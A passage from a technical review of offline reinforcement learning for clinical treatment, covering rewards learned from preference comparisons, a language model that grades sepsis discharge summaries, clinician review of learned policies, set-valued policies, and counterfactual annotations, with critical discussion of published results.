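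The learned weight moved sensibly, towards physicians as the community labels became noisier and towards the community as the physician labels became more biased. It stayed near 0.5 when both sets of labels were poor.

But closer agreement with the labels did not always make predictions more accurate. Prediction error was lowest when $\alpha$ was between about 0.4 and 0.6, even when one group's labels were worse. In those cases, the learned weight tended to move close to 0 or 1. This probably loses useful information, because corrupting a group's labels leaves its representation of the scenario intact, and the prediction then almost ignores that representation.

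The simulation also treats disagreement as error. Each scenario has a correct answer, and a group's labels differ from it only because of noise or bias. This could describe a dispute about whether a patient will take her tablets, but not the cholesterol example, where neither group is mistaken about the drugs and they disagree because they have different priorities. In that case there is no true outcome to learn $\alpha$ from, so someone has to decide how much weight the patient's priorities should get.

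## Learning a reward from comparisons of patient courses

Clinicians can compare patients' courses instead of putting numbers in a reward table. A doctor reads two courses and says which went better, and a statistical model estimates rewards that would explain her answers. She can consider things that nobody has written a reward term for, such as how long a patient was confused or in pain.

### From comparisons to a reward

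The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory, the chance that the expert prefers the first of two trajectories is

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))}}$$

If two trajectories have total rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance of preferring the first. Equal totals imply 50%, and a difference of 3 implies 95%.

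A neural network gives each state and treatment a reward, and the total is the sum over all steps. Training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i\left[y_i\log P_\theta(\tau_1^i\succ\tau_2^i)+(1-y_i)\log P_\theta(\tau_2^i\succ\tau_1^i)\right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the expert preferred the first trajectory in pair $i$ and 0 if she preferred the second. In the example above, the pair adds 0.37 to the loss if she preferred the first trajectory and 1.17 if she preferred the second.

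Each answer contains little information, because "the first patient did better" does not indicate which of the many treatment decisions led to the better outcome. The model has to infer this from many pairs.

It also matters whether the two trajectories belong to the same patient. If they do, as in a simulator, any difference between them comes from treatment or chance. If they belong to different patients, the patient who started out healthier will usually do better regardless of treatment. The model may then reward a treatment just because healthier patients tend to receive it.

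### From the reward to a policy

Once the reward network is trained, it can score every step in the hospital's records, including those from stays that no expert compared. A standard offline algorithm then learns a policy from the scored records.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) presents an actor-critic method for records in which each trajectory has a numerical outcome. The method fits a reward to those outcomes by squared regression, then trains a policy that is deliberately pessimistic about poorly supported estimates. To learn from comparisons instead, the paper changes only the reward-fitting step, replacing squared regression with logistic regression.

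So the policy still has all the problems of offline learning, and the reward network can also be wrong about states and treatments that were rare in the compared trajectories.

### Comparisons computed from a treatment goal

In *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Kamra and Liu (2021) had a program make the comparisons. Two policies treat the same simulated patient, and the program checks which result better meets a preset goal. One goal is survival alone. Another puts survival first and, among survivors, prefers a lower sum of tumour size and drug toxicity. The program uses these comparisons to update the reward, and both policies learn from the new reward before treating more patients.

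In the cancer simulator, a policy chose one of four doses each month for six months. The results below are averages over ten random starts.

| How the policy was chosen | Survival | Tumour size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed dose for everyone | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| Reward of 1 for survival and −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Best weighted sum of several goals | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Comparisons by survival | 31.5% | 0.46 |
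| Comparisons by survival, then tumour size and toxicity | 31.3% | 0.39 |

The second and fourth rows use the same information, which patients survived, so the gain of 4.5 percentage points can't come from a better description of the goal. It more likely comes from the timing of feedback, since the learned reward gives it at every step and the ordinary survival reward only at the end. The advantage over the best weighted sum is less certain, because that method's survival rate had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between random starts.

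The study's most useful practical finding is that keeping ties improved the learned policy. A pair was tied if both simulated patients died, and only about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs had a clear winner. Earlier methods mostly discarded ties. When Xu and colleagues did the same, the reward model gave one of two equally bad courses a 75% chance of being preferred, and the resulting policy had a poor survival rate. When they kept the ties and labelled them 0.5, which penalises the model for ranking one course above the other, survival rose above 30%. Clinicians who compare patients should probably have an "about the same" option too.

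Close contests also helped. Policies learned best when they competed against an equally capable policy, and worst against one that chose doses at random.

In the sepsis simulator, the policy decided when to filter the patient's blood. A reward learned from comparisons led to slightly higher survival than a hand-written reward, with 7% to 14% fewer procedures depending on how the policy used the learned reward. A weighted sum of goals led to even fewer procedures, but more patients died.

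All these policies learned by treating simulated patients, so the study does not show that the approach works offline. It also does not test human judgement, because the program always applied the goal correctly.

### When one goal comes first

A doctor may refuse to accept a dangerous fall in white blood cells, however much the tumour shrinks. A weighted sum can't represent this priority, because a large enough gain on one term always makes up for a loss on another. Xu and colleagues wrote the priority into the program that made the comparisons, whereas Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, infer it from the results of the comparisons.

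Their method, LORI, learns several rewards in order of priority. A lower-priority reward matters only when the options are nearly tied on those above it. For reward $i$, the chance that option $x$ is clearly better than option $y$ is

$$P(x\succ_i y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\left(r_i(x)-r_i(y)-\varepsilon_i\right)}}$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the smallest difference that the expert cares about and $\alpha_i$ sets how consistent she is. The chance of a near tie, $P(x\equiv_i y)$, is whatever remains after subtracting the chances that $x$ is clearly better and that $y$ is. With two rewards,

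$$P(x\succ y)=P(x\succ_1 y)+P(x\equiv_1 y)\,P(x\succ_2 y)$$

The cancer simulation sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at about 22 for both rewards. Suppose the aim is an average white cell count of at least 5, and plan A keeps it at 4.8 and plan B at 4.6, but plan B shrinks the tumour far more. The expert still prefers plan A about 90% of the time. If the counts were equal, there would be an 80% chance of a near tie on the first reward, and the expert would prefer plan B about 90% of the time.

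The demonstrations came from simulated clinicians who followed the best policy half the time and chose at random otherwise. The simulation then generated 1,000 comparisons from the two true rewards. LORI predicted new comparisons correctly 92.4% of the time. T-REX, a 2019 method that fits a single reward to comparisons, reached 89.1%, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from the demonstrations reached 88.1%.

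| Policy | How often its results were preferred to the simulated clinicians' |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 55.7% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 65.6% |
| Single reward from comparisons | 65.7% |
| LORI | 71.5% |
| Best possible | 75.1% |

A single reward learned from comparisons did only as well here as one inferred from demonstrations, so the improvement came from learning two rewards in the right order. But the simulated expert followed exactly the kind of rule that LORI assumes, which favours the method. In further simulations with only one true reward, LORI still did best, but by a smaller margin.

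Hüyük and colleagues also applied LORI to real liver transplants in the United States. They counted each transplant as a preference for the recipient over everyone else waiting. The 3,942 livers that became available in 2019 produced about 2.45 million comparisons. They described each patient by need, estimated from expected survival without a transplant, and by benefit, the extra days of life the liver would probably provide.

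A single reward implied that about 104 extra days of benefit could outweigh a 65-day difference in need. LORI found that almost no benefit could outweigh a larger difference. This matches US allocation, in which patients get offers according to how ill they are and clinicians then decide whether to accept. Nobody asked clinicians which of two patients should have the liver, so the result describes the allocation rules at least as much as any doctor's priorities.

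### Choosing which courses to show the expert

Clinicians have limited time, so it helps to ask them about the most informative pairs. An earlier method, OPRL, picks pairs from the recorded trajectories, either at random or where its reward models disagree most. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show the expert simulated trajectories instead. Their method, Sim-OPRL, works as follows:

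1. Fit several models of how patients respond to treatment, using the hospital's records.
2. Fit several reward models to the comparisons collected so far.
3. Train the best policy for each reward model, with a penalty for entering states where the patient models disagree.
4. Simulate patients under these policies, and show the expert the two trajectories whose ranking the reward models disagree about most.
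5. Add her answer to the data and return to the second step.

The final policy maximises the average learned reward minus two penalties. One penalty grows with disagreement between the reward models, and the other with disagreement between the patient models. The researchers choose a weight for each penalty, and higher weights make the policy more cautious.

OPRL can select questions about treatments that no good policy would use, only because its reward models score them differently, while Sim-OPRL limits its questions to policies that could still be the best.

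Pace and colleagues tested both methods in a sepsis simulator where patients could be treated with antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. They started from 10,000 simulated records and counted the comparisons needed to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale. Sim-OPRL needed about 225, while the version of OPRL that looks for disagreement needed 642. If each comparison took a clinician three minutes, Sim-OPRL would require about 11 hours of work instead of 32. A method that could try treatments on the simulator's patients while learning needed 75 comparisons.

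Asking the expert for more comparisons is an inefficient way to make up for a patient model learned from poor records. In the theoretical analysis, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy and $\epsilon_T$ is the shortfall caused by errors in the patient model. If the acceptable shortfall is 20 points and the patient model accounts for 10 of them, the expert has to make four times as many comparisons as with a perfect model. If the model accounts for 15, she has to make 16 times as many.

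In a small test problem, the methods generally needed fewer comparisons when the recorded decisions were better. But perfect decisions made learning harder, because the trajectories were all nearly the same and there was little to compare.

The simulator supplied the answers from its own reward, which was 1 for survival and −1 for death. A doctor would have a harder task, because she would be judging invented patients, and errors in the patient model might make some of their courses medically implausible. One advantage of invented patients is that the hospital does not have to share real records with her.

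### Grading discharge summaries with a language model

Doctors' discharge summaries already describe how treatment went. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) turn these descriptions into comparisons of patient courses, using a method called Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR).

The language model GPT-OSS-120B reads each summary and grades the patient's course from 1 to 5. Patients who died get 1 if the deterioration was rapid or potentially modifiable and 2 if it was prolonged or largely irreversible. Survivors get 3 if severe complications remained, 4 for a partial recovery and 5 for a good one. The model also gives each summary a relevance score between 0 and 1 for how informative it is about sepsis treatment.

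A stay with a higher grade counts as preferred to one with a lower grade. For stays $i$ and $j$ with a grade gap of $\Delta$ and relevance scores $\eta_i$ and $\eta_j$, the pair's loss is

$$\Delta\,\eta_i\,\eta_j\,\log\left(1+e^{m-(R(\tau_i)-R(\tau_j))}\right)$$

With $m=0$, the logarithm is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The margin $m$ grows with the grade gap, so the reward has to separate stays graded 5 and 1 more widely than stays graded 5 and 4. A pair of stays with grades of 5 and 2 and relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.8, respectively, has a weight of $3\times0.9\times0.8=2.16$. A pair with grades of 4 and 3 and relevance scores of 0.5 has a weight of 0.25.

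This weighting gives survival a large role, because two survivors can differ by at most two grades, while a survivor and a patient who died can differ by four. The main reason to read the summaries is to distinguish between survivors, but these distinctions tend to count for less in training.

The data covered 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, 15% of which ended in death. Tan and colleagues used up to 72 hours of each stay, divided into four-hour steps, with the usual 25 dose combinations. They trained a policy on the learned reward with conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated value of treatments poorly supported by the records. They also trained policies on a survival reward and two hand-written rewards, using the same algorithm and settings so that only the reward differed.

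### Does the language model grade like a clinician?

Three clinicians, all authors of the paper, graded 150 of the summaries on the same scale. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | Between clinicians | Between model and clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for the course grade | 0.917 | 0.910 |
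| Same course grade | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Within one grade | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Weighted kappa for relevance | 0.684 | 0.661 |
| Same relevance category | 51.8% | 48.7% |

Some of this agreement is easy to reach, because the grade encodes survival and a discharge summary normally makes clear whether the patient died. Suppose all five grades were equally common, and two raters agreed on who had died but chose at random among the remaining grades. Their weighted kappa would still be 0.75, but they would give the same grade only 40% of the time. The exact agreement of 72% therefore shows that the model and the clinicians agreed on more than survival. The paper does not report agreement among survivors alone, which would be useful to know.

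The relevance scores were less consistent, even between clinicians. They still seem to help, because leaving them out weakened the link between the learned reward and patients' outcomes. For example, the correlation with days free of organ support in the first week fell from 0.48 to 0.44.

As a control, Tan and colleagues shuffled the grades among the stays and trained the reward again. The correlations with outcomes almost disappeared, with none larger than 0.12. This shows that the original correlations came from the grades, not the training procedure. But it doesn't show that the grades measure the quality of treatment, because shuffling also breaks the grades' link with survival and with how ill the patients were.

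| Correlation of total reward with | CN-PR | Survival reward | Shuffled grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days free of organ support | 0.48 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| Discharge score | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Death | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.03 |

The discharge score is a weak test of the reward because discharge destination also helped to produce the reward. The score ranks where patients went after hospital, with home at the top, and the language model's instructions explain how to take that destination into account when grading.

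Differences in patients' initial condition are a bigger problem, because each comparison is between two different patients. The learned reward penalised higher doses of both drugs in patients with mild organ failure. Those doses may have been unnecessary, but the penalty could also come from hidden confounding, if doctors gave higher doses to patients who looked worse than their records suggested.

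### What the CN-PR policy results measure

Tan and colleagues measured how far each patient's actual doses were from each policy's recommendations, then tested whether patients further from the policy had worse outcomes. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and several measures of initial severity. They chose this test over off-policy evaluation, whose value estimates they considered unsuitable for comparing policies because each reward defines value differently. The table gives the difference in outcome associated with being one standard deviation further from each policy.

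| Outcome | CN-PR policy | Survival-reward policy | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days free of organ support in the first week | −0.84 | −0.62 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | −4.2 |
| Odds of death | 1.62 times | 1.65 times | 0.99 times |

Patients whose treatment was closer to the CN-PR policy recovered faster, and this association was stronger than for the survival-reward policy. Closeness to either policy had nearly the same association with death.

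The paper acknowledges that these are associations, and the last column gives a reason for caution. A random policy contains no medical knowledge, yet patients whose treatment was further from it came out of shock about four hours sooner. One likely reason is that distance from a policy partly measures how much treatment a patient received. A random choice among five dose levels is on average 2 levels from no treatment but only 1.2 from the middle dose. Patients who needed no vasopressor would therefore tend to be far from the random policy, and they would also tend to recover quickly.

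The same thing could explain some of the CN-PR result. That policy recommends minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, so those who received much more than it recommended may have become sicker after the initial measurements. The paper also reports that patients whose treatment differed more from the policy's recommendations received more fluid and vasopressor. This would be true of almost any policy that recommends low doses, but the paper interprets it as a sign that the policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment.

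The external validation used 4,404 patients from an Amsterdam hospital. The hospital's data lacked some variables, so Tan and colleagues trained a second reward on MIMIC-IV using only the variables that both databases had, and applied it unchanged to the Dutch patients. Its correlation with days free of organ support was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the survival reward. The reward therefore transferred well to another country. The researchers trained new policies on the Dutch data, so this validation did not test whether the original policies would transfer.

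The CN-PR policy's advantage over the survival-reward policy was smaller in Amsterdam. A one-standard-deviation increase in distance from the CN-PR policy was associated with 0.59 fewer days free of organ support, compared with 0.52 fewer for the survival-reward policy, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Greater distance from the random policy was again associated with faster recovery from shock, but this time also with a higher risk of death.

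### Who made the comparisons

None of these four methods learned its reward from comparisons that practising clinicians had made for that purpose. Xu and colleagues computed the comparisons from a treatment goal, while the LORI cancer study and Sim-OPRL derived them from simulated rewards. The liver study used real allocations, but nobody stated a preference between two patients. CN-PR comes closest because doctors wrote the summaries, but a language model did the grading and the three clinicians only checked a sample. These studies did not test the usual argument for this approach, that clinicians find it easier to make comparisons than to write a reward function. They also did not test how often clinicians would agree on which of two treatment courses was better.

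Research on medical language models uses preference pairs too. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model. For a question $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

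Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ controls how sharply preferences affect $\pi_\theta$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a different score, which is higher the more an answer's probability has risen since this stage began.

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025) uses DPO to match expert preferences between answers that contain both clinical reasoning and a treatment plan. This is closer to comparing treatments, but each pair is still two written answers rather than two patient courses. DPO trains on the whole answer, so a preference for clearer reasoning could also make the model more likely to recommend the accompanying treatment, even if the expert had no view on that treatment.

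Other medical preference pairs have little to do with treatment. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025), the preferred answer is a more soothing rewrite of a doctor's reply, and the rejected answer is the doctor's original. A model trained on these pairs learns to comfort patients better, but the pairs don't show which treatment is better. Clinicians' overrides of recommended treatments could be a more direct source of treatment preferences, since a clinician who replaces a recommended dose has compared two treatments for the same patient.

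## Clinicians as reviewers of a learned policy

Clinicians can still change how a learned policy affects patients. Before anyone uses it, they can compare its recommendations with real patients' notes and ask the researchers to fix the data or the model. At the bedside, they can choose among several acceptable treatments, respond to the system's queries or override it. They can also improve the policy's evaluation by predicting how patients would have done on other treatments.

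### Checking recommendations against patients' notes

A retrospective value estimate summarizes thousands of patients in one number, which can hide recommendations that most doctors would reject. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to find them. The team tested it on their own replication of the AI Clinician, the 2018 sepsis policy, using real clinicians' decisions from 20,090 MIMIC admissions. The replication sorts patients' measurements into 750 states and models how patients move between them, so the team can simulate a patient's predicted course under the learned policy.

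The method has three steps:

1. Select patients for whom the recommended treatment or the predicted outcome is surprising.
2. Simulate these patients' stays under the policy, and compare the simulations with the recorded vital signs and the clinical notes.
3. Check whether anything implausible is common across the whole dataset, and change the study if it is.

A clinician has time to read only a few sets of notes, so the choice of cases matters. To find surprising treatments, Ji and colleagues looked for states in which clinicians had given the policy's recommended treatment at most 1% of the time. They found 15 and picked one in which most measurements were normal. The clinicians' most common choice there was 30 mL of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep the intravenous line open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 µg per kg per minute.

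To find surprising outcomes, they simulated five stays for each patient and subtracted the patient's actual reward from the simulated average. They then looked for the starting states with the largest average gap. From one of these, they chose a patient who had died but survived in all five simulated stays.

### What the sepsis review found

The patient with the surprising treatment was recovering well from coronary bypass surgery. By the time the simulations began, her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors. Her scans had shown signs of fluid in the lungs, and they were giving her diuretics to remove the excess. The policy would have restarted both fluids and vasopressors. Two of her five simulated stays also ended within four hours of a vasopressor dose, although doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before they leave intensive care.

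The patient with the surprising outcome had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia. He, his family and his doctors eventually decided against further aggressive treatment. The simulations predicted that he would survive with small amounts of fluid and vasopressor, which could not have treated the cancer.

Two patients can't show that a model is wrong in general, so the researchers turned these oddities into checks on the full dataset.

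The policy often recommended high vasopressor doses based on data from very few patients. In the first patient's state, clinicians had given the recommended combination only six times, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 148 survived, or 92%. Even if the rare combination were no better, the chance that all six would survive would be about 60%. The algorithm did not account for this uncertainty and chose the treatment with the perfect record. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, the data contained an average of 6.4 examples of it. Among these 100 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor in 99, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87.

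The early discharges came partly from how the original study prepared the data. It cut off each trajectory after 20 steps and attached the patient's 90-day outcome as if the stay had ended there, though many of these patients were still in intensive care. The model does not use the step number, so it could not learn that these endings happened only at step 20, and it predicted too many endings at earlier steps.

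This may also help explain why patients were discharged while on vasopressors. In the training data, 4.9% of patients discharged alive had a vasopressor dose recorded in their last window, compared with 52.8% in the simulations. Another likely cause is that each four-hour window records the highest dose, so a patient who stopped the drug early in the window still appears to be on it.

The researchers could respond to these findings by handling unfinished stays differently, requiring more examples of a treatment before the policy recommends it, or adding diagnoses such as cancer to the state. Ji and colleagues did not retrain the policy with these changes, so the study doesn't show how much they would help. Some later methods, such as Sun and Tang's probability threshold, deal with rare treatments directly.

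Trajectory inspection is better at finding departures from normal practice than errors in normal practice. If doctors habitually gave too little fluid and the policy did the same, neither selection rule would be likely to pick out the affected patients. Reviewers may also reject a good recommendation because it is unfamiliar. Tang and Wiens warn that this kind of expert review is hard to standardise and may be prone to confirmation bias.

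### Offering more than one treatment

If survival is the only reward, two doses can have nearly the same estimated value even when one has worse side effects. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes set-valued policies, which offer every treatment whose estimated value is close to the best. The clinician or patient then chooses one of these treatments, using information that the reward leaves out.

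A tolerance, $\zeta$, sets how close a treatment's value must be to the best one. Suppose three treatments have values of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60, and the tolerance is 5%. The cut-off is $0.95\times0.80=0.76$, so the treatments valued at 0.80 and 0.78 remain. The tolerance is a percentage because a fixed margin would allow too large a loss for the sickest patients. Losing 4 points matters much more to a patient whose best possible value is 20 than to one whose best possible value is 90.

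Applying this cut-off to ordinary action values is unsafe when there are several decisions. Ordinary action values are calculated as if the patient will get the best treatment at every later step, but the clinician will be choosing from a set of treatments at those steps too. If she gave up 5% of the remaining value at each of 18 steps, the patient would end up with about 40% of the best possible value.

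Tang and colleagues deal with this by assuming the worst permitted choice at every later step:

$$V^\pi(s)=\min_{a\in\pi(s)}Q^\pi(s,a),\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the set of treatments offered in state $s$. The set includes a treatment only if $Q^\pi(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)V^*(s)$, where $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value. If the values are correct, the total loss then stays within 5% whichever treatments the clinician chooses from the sets.

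The algorithm first estimates $V^*$ by ordinary Q-learning and then goes through the recorded trajectories again. At each recorded step, it updates its estimate using the worst treatment that currently qualifies in the next state, or the best treatment if none qualifies. This process has been proven to converge to a valid answer only when rewards are never negative and patients never return to an earlier state. The sepsis task breaks both conditions, because a death scores −100 and patients can move back and forth between states.

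The clinical experiment used clinicians' decisions for 20,940 MIMIC patients with sepsis. A critical-care physician advised on more realistic fluid levels, and in each state the algorithm considered only treatments that clinicians had given at least five times. With a 5% tolerance, it offered more than one treatment in half of the states.

On a scale from −100 to 100, the clinicians' average return was 73.1. The policy that recommends a single best treatment had estimated values of 91.6 and 92.2 under two off-policy estimators, and the set-valued policy, which offers a choice of treatments, had 84.3 and 89.7. Offering a choice lowered the estimated value by about 8% under one estimator and 3% under the other.

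These values are less certain than they look. The paper reports that 2,801 of 4,189 test trajectories were usable, but only because the researchers gave 1% of the probability to treatments outside the set. The trajectory of a patient who received one of those treatments counts as usable even if its weight is tiny. The minimum of five examples is also the one that let the AI Clinician recommend a vasopressor based on six patients.

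The physician, also an author, helped interpret the sets. Many grouped similar amounts of fluid, which seems sensible. In some states, however, very high doses of both drugs counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. The paper suggests that these patients were so ill that either choice led to a similar outcome. Hidden confounding could produce the same pattern if doctors gave the highest doses to patients who were already dying. A clinician who is offered both options as near equivalents therefore has good reason to doubt the estimates.

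Healthier patients had more options on average, which the researchers attribute to treatment mattering less when a patient is stable. But the percentage tolerance also contributes, because it allows a loss of 4.5 points when a patient's best value is 90 and only 1 point when it is 20.

No clinician used the sets to make decisions, so the study does not show whether clinicians would choose well from them.

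### Consulting an expert only when uncertain

Reviewing every recommendation takes time that busy clinicians may not have. The system that Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, describe asks an expert only when its own value estimates differ too much. Five networks each estimate the value of every treatment. The uncertainty score is

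$$u(s)=\tanh\left(\max_a\frac{\sigma_a(s)}{|\mu_a(s)|}\right)$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five estimates for treatment $a$ (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). A score above 0.2 triggers a query. If the treatment with the widest relative spread has estimates of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the score is 0.16 and the system does not ask. With estimates of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, the score is 0.31 and it does.

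Subtracting 8 from every estimate for every treatment would not change which treatment is best, but would raise the first score from 0.16 to at least 0.66. The system can also ask about a patient because the networks disagree about a treatment that nobody would choose.

Qin and colleagues tested the system on simulated patients with a simulated expert. Partway through, they made the incoming patients older to see how the system handled a change. The system queried the expert on 13.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% for a standard deep Q-network.

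Every method had a perfect safety score, but this is weak evidence that the system chose its queries well. The study counted a recommendation as safe if it passed fixed rules on vital signs and unsuitable drugs, and all the methods had the same safety rules. A lower query rate is an improvement only if the system makes good decisions when it doesn't ask, and the study does not report whether it asked about the decisions it would have got wrong.

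The system also collects uncertain cases and sends them to the expert in varied batches. This is efficient for training, since the answers help to update the networks, but a doctor treating a patient may need an answer straight away. (Critically low oxygen triggers a separate rule, which switches to a conservative treatment and asks the expert.)

Agreement between networks is also weak evidence that their estimates are right, because they learn from the same data. If doctors gave high doses mainly to patients who looked worse than their records suggested, all five networks could undervalue high doses by a similar amount. The networks would then agree on a wrong estimate, and the system would not request a clinician's review.

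### How intensive-care clinicians respond to recommendations

The effect of a system's recommendations on patients depends on what clinicians do with them. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed 24 practising intensive-care clinicians as they made decisions about four real patients from the MIMIC-IV database. The recommendations came from an AI Clinician model that the researchers had retrained on 18,143 patients. They chose moments when its advice differed from what clinicians had most often done in the same state.

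Each clinician treated the first patient without AI advice. For the second patient, the clinician read a written recommendation. For the third, the recommendation came with a chart of the measurements that had most influenced how the model classified the patient. For the fourth, it came instead with a chart of five possible treatments, showing each one's estimated value and how often clinicians had chosen it. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers sorted them into four groups.

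| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed a recommendation fully or set it aside |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Clinicians negotiated with the system in several ways. One agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor, but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids did not work. Another, who already agreed with the general plan, was glad to let the system suggest the amount of fluid. Even in this group, the advice had no influence on half of the decisions. How clinicians used the advice did not seem to depend on seniority, and both clinicians who relied on the system were senior physicians.

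Participants made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time with its advice and 33% of the time without it. Each condition had 24 decisions, so the difference is about two decisions. The comparison covered only whether to increase, reduce or not change each treatment, so a clinician could match the AI and still give a very different dose.

A clinician can also match the AI without having accepted its advice. For two of the four patients, most of the senior physicians who decided without AI chose what the system would have recommended.

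Agreement with the senior physicians' majority choice fell from 63% without AI to 50% with it. Only six of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from that majority fully matched the AI's advice. The differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that advice can lead a clinician to an option that neither she nor the system would have chosen alone.

Explanations changed clinicians' opinions more than their decisions. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of influential measurements than with text alone. Agreement with the AI stayed about the same. Participants also found cases harder when they had the chart of alternative treatments than when they had no AI. The order of the cases could partly explain this, since the case without AI always came first and the one with alternatives always came last.

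Clinicians often had specific reasons for resisting the advice. Eleven said they would want to collect more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to find out whether fluid would help. The system had no access to such tests. Eight expected it to follow the sepsis guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors. Some also found the doses unrealistic. One participant compared a fluid level of 75 mL over four hours to sprinkling water on the patient.

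The study measured decisions, not patient outcomes, and nobody knows which treatments were best for these four patients. It therefore can't show whether the clinicians who ignored the system made better decisions than those who relied on it.

Recording advice as simply accepted or rejected can hide partial acceptance. If a policy recommends giving fluid and a vasopressor together, a doctor who gives the fluid now and the vasopressor two hours later has followed much of the advice, but a database might record an override. (A later section covers how an algorithm could learn from overrides.) Partial acceptance also complicates evaluation. If a policy's estimated value assumes that a patient gets both drugs together, it doesn't apply to a patient who gets one now and the other later.

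### Adding experts' predictions to the evaluation

Clinicians can also provide counterfactual annotations, which help estimate a policy's value before anyone follows it. In the earlier example of one patient who always recovers and one who never does, adding an annotation to the data as an ordinary trajectory counts the recovering patient twice and raises the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3.

When Tang and Wiens split each patient's weight instead, the importance sampling estimate becomes:

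$$\hat v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a w_i^a\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s_i)}{\pi_b^+(a\mid s_i)}\,c_i^a$$

For patient $i$, $c_i^a$ is the real outcome if she received treatment $a$, and the annotation if she did not. The weights $w_i^a$ sum to 1, and treatments without an annotation get a weight of 0. The denominator $\pi_b^+$ is the behaviour policy adjusted by these weights, so it can be above zero for a treatment that clinicians never gave.

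In the example, both patients received treatment A. The new policy would give B to the kind of patient who recovers and A to the other. The recovering patient's weight is split equally between her real outcome on A and her annotated outcome on B. The new policy never gives her A, so her real outcome contributes nothing, and her annotated outcome contributes $0.5\times(1/0.5)\times1=1$. The second patient contributes 0, so the average over the two real patients is 1/2, which is correct.

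Annotation is harder for a sequence of treatments, because the expert has to predict the patient's total future reward if the patient gets the other treatment now and is then treated under the new policy for the rest of the stay. A clinician could more easily predict what would happen if usual care followed, so Tang and Wiens also tested annotations that assume usual care, with and without a correction based on a patient model learned from the records.

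The comparison used a sepsis simulator, with 1,000 simulated patients in each of 50 datasets. The annotations were also simulated. The last column shows how closely the estimated ranking of policies matches the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| How the evaluation used annotations | Typical error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Ideal annotations added as ordinary trajectories | 0.128 | 0.09 |
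| Ideal annotations with shared weights | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Annotations that assume usual care, with shared weights | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| The same, after correction | 0.028 | 0.98 |

Adding perfect predictions in the wrong way made the evaluation worse than using none. With shared weights, even predictions made in response to the wrong question were useful.

Collecting enough annotations is difficult in practice. With 25 dose combinations and a stay of 13 steps, a complete set would require 312 predictions for a single patient. If some are missing, the estimate can be more variable than one made without annotations. Tang and Wiens suggest training a model on the available annotations to predict the missing ones, which can reduce the variance but may add bias.

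### When the annotations are wrong

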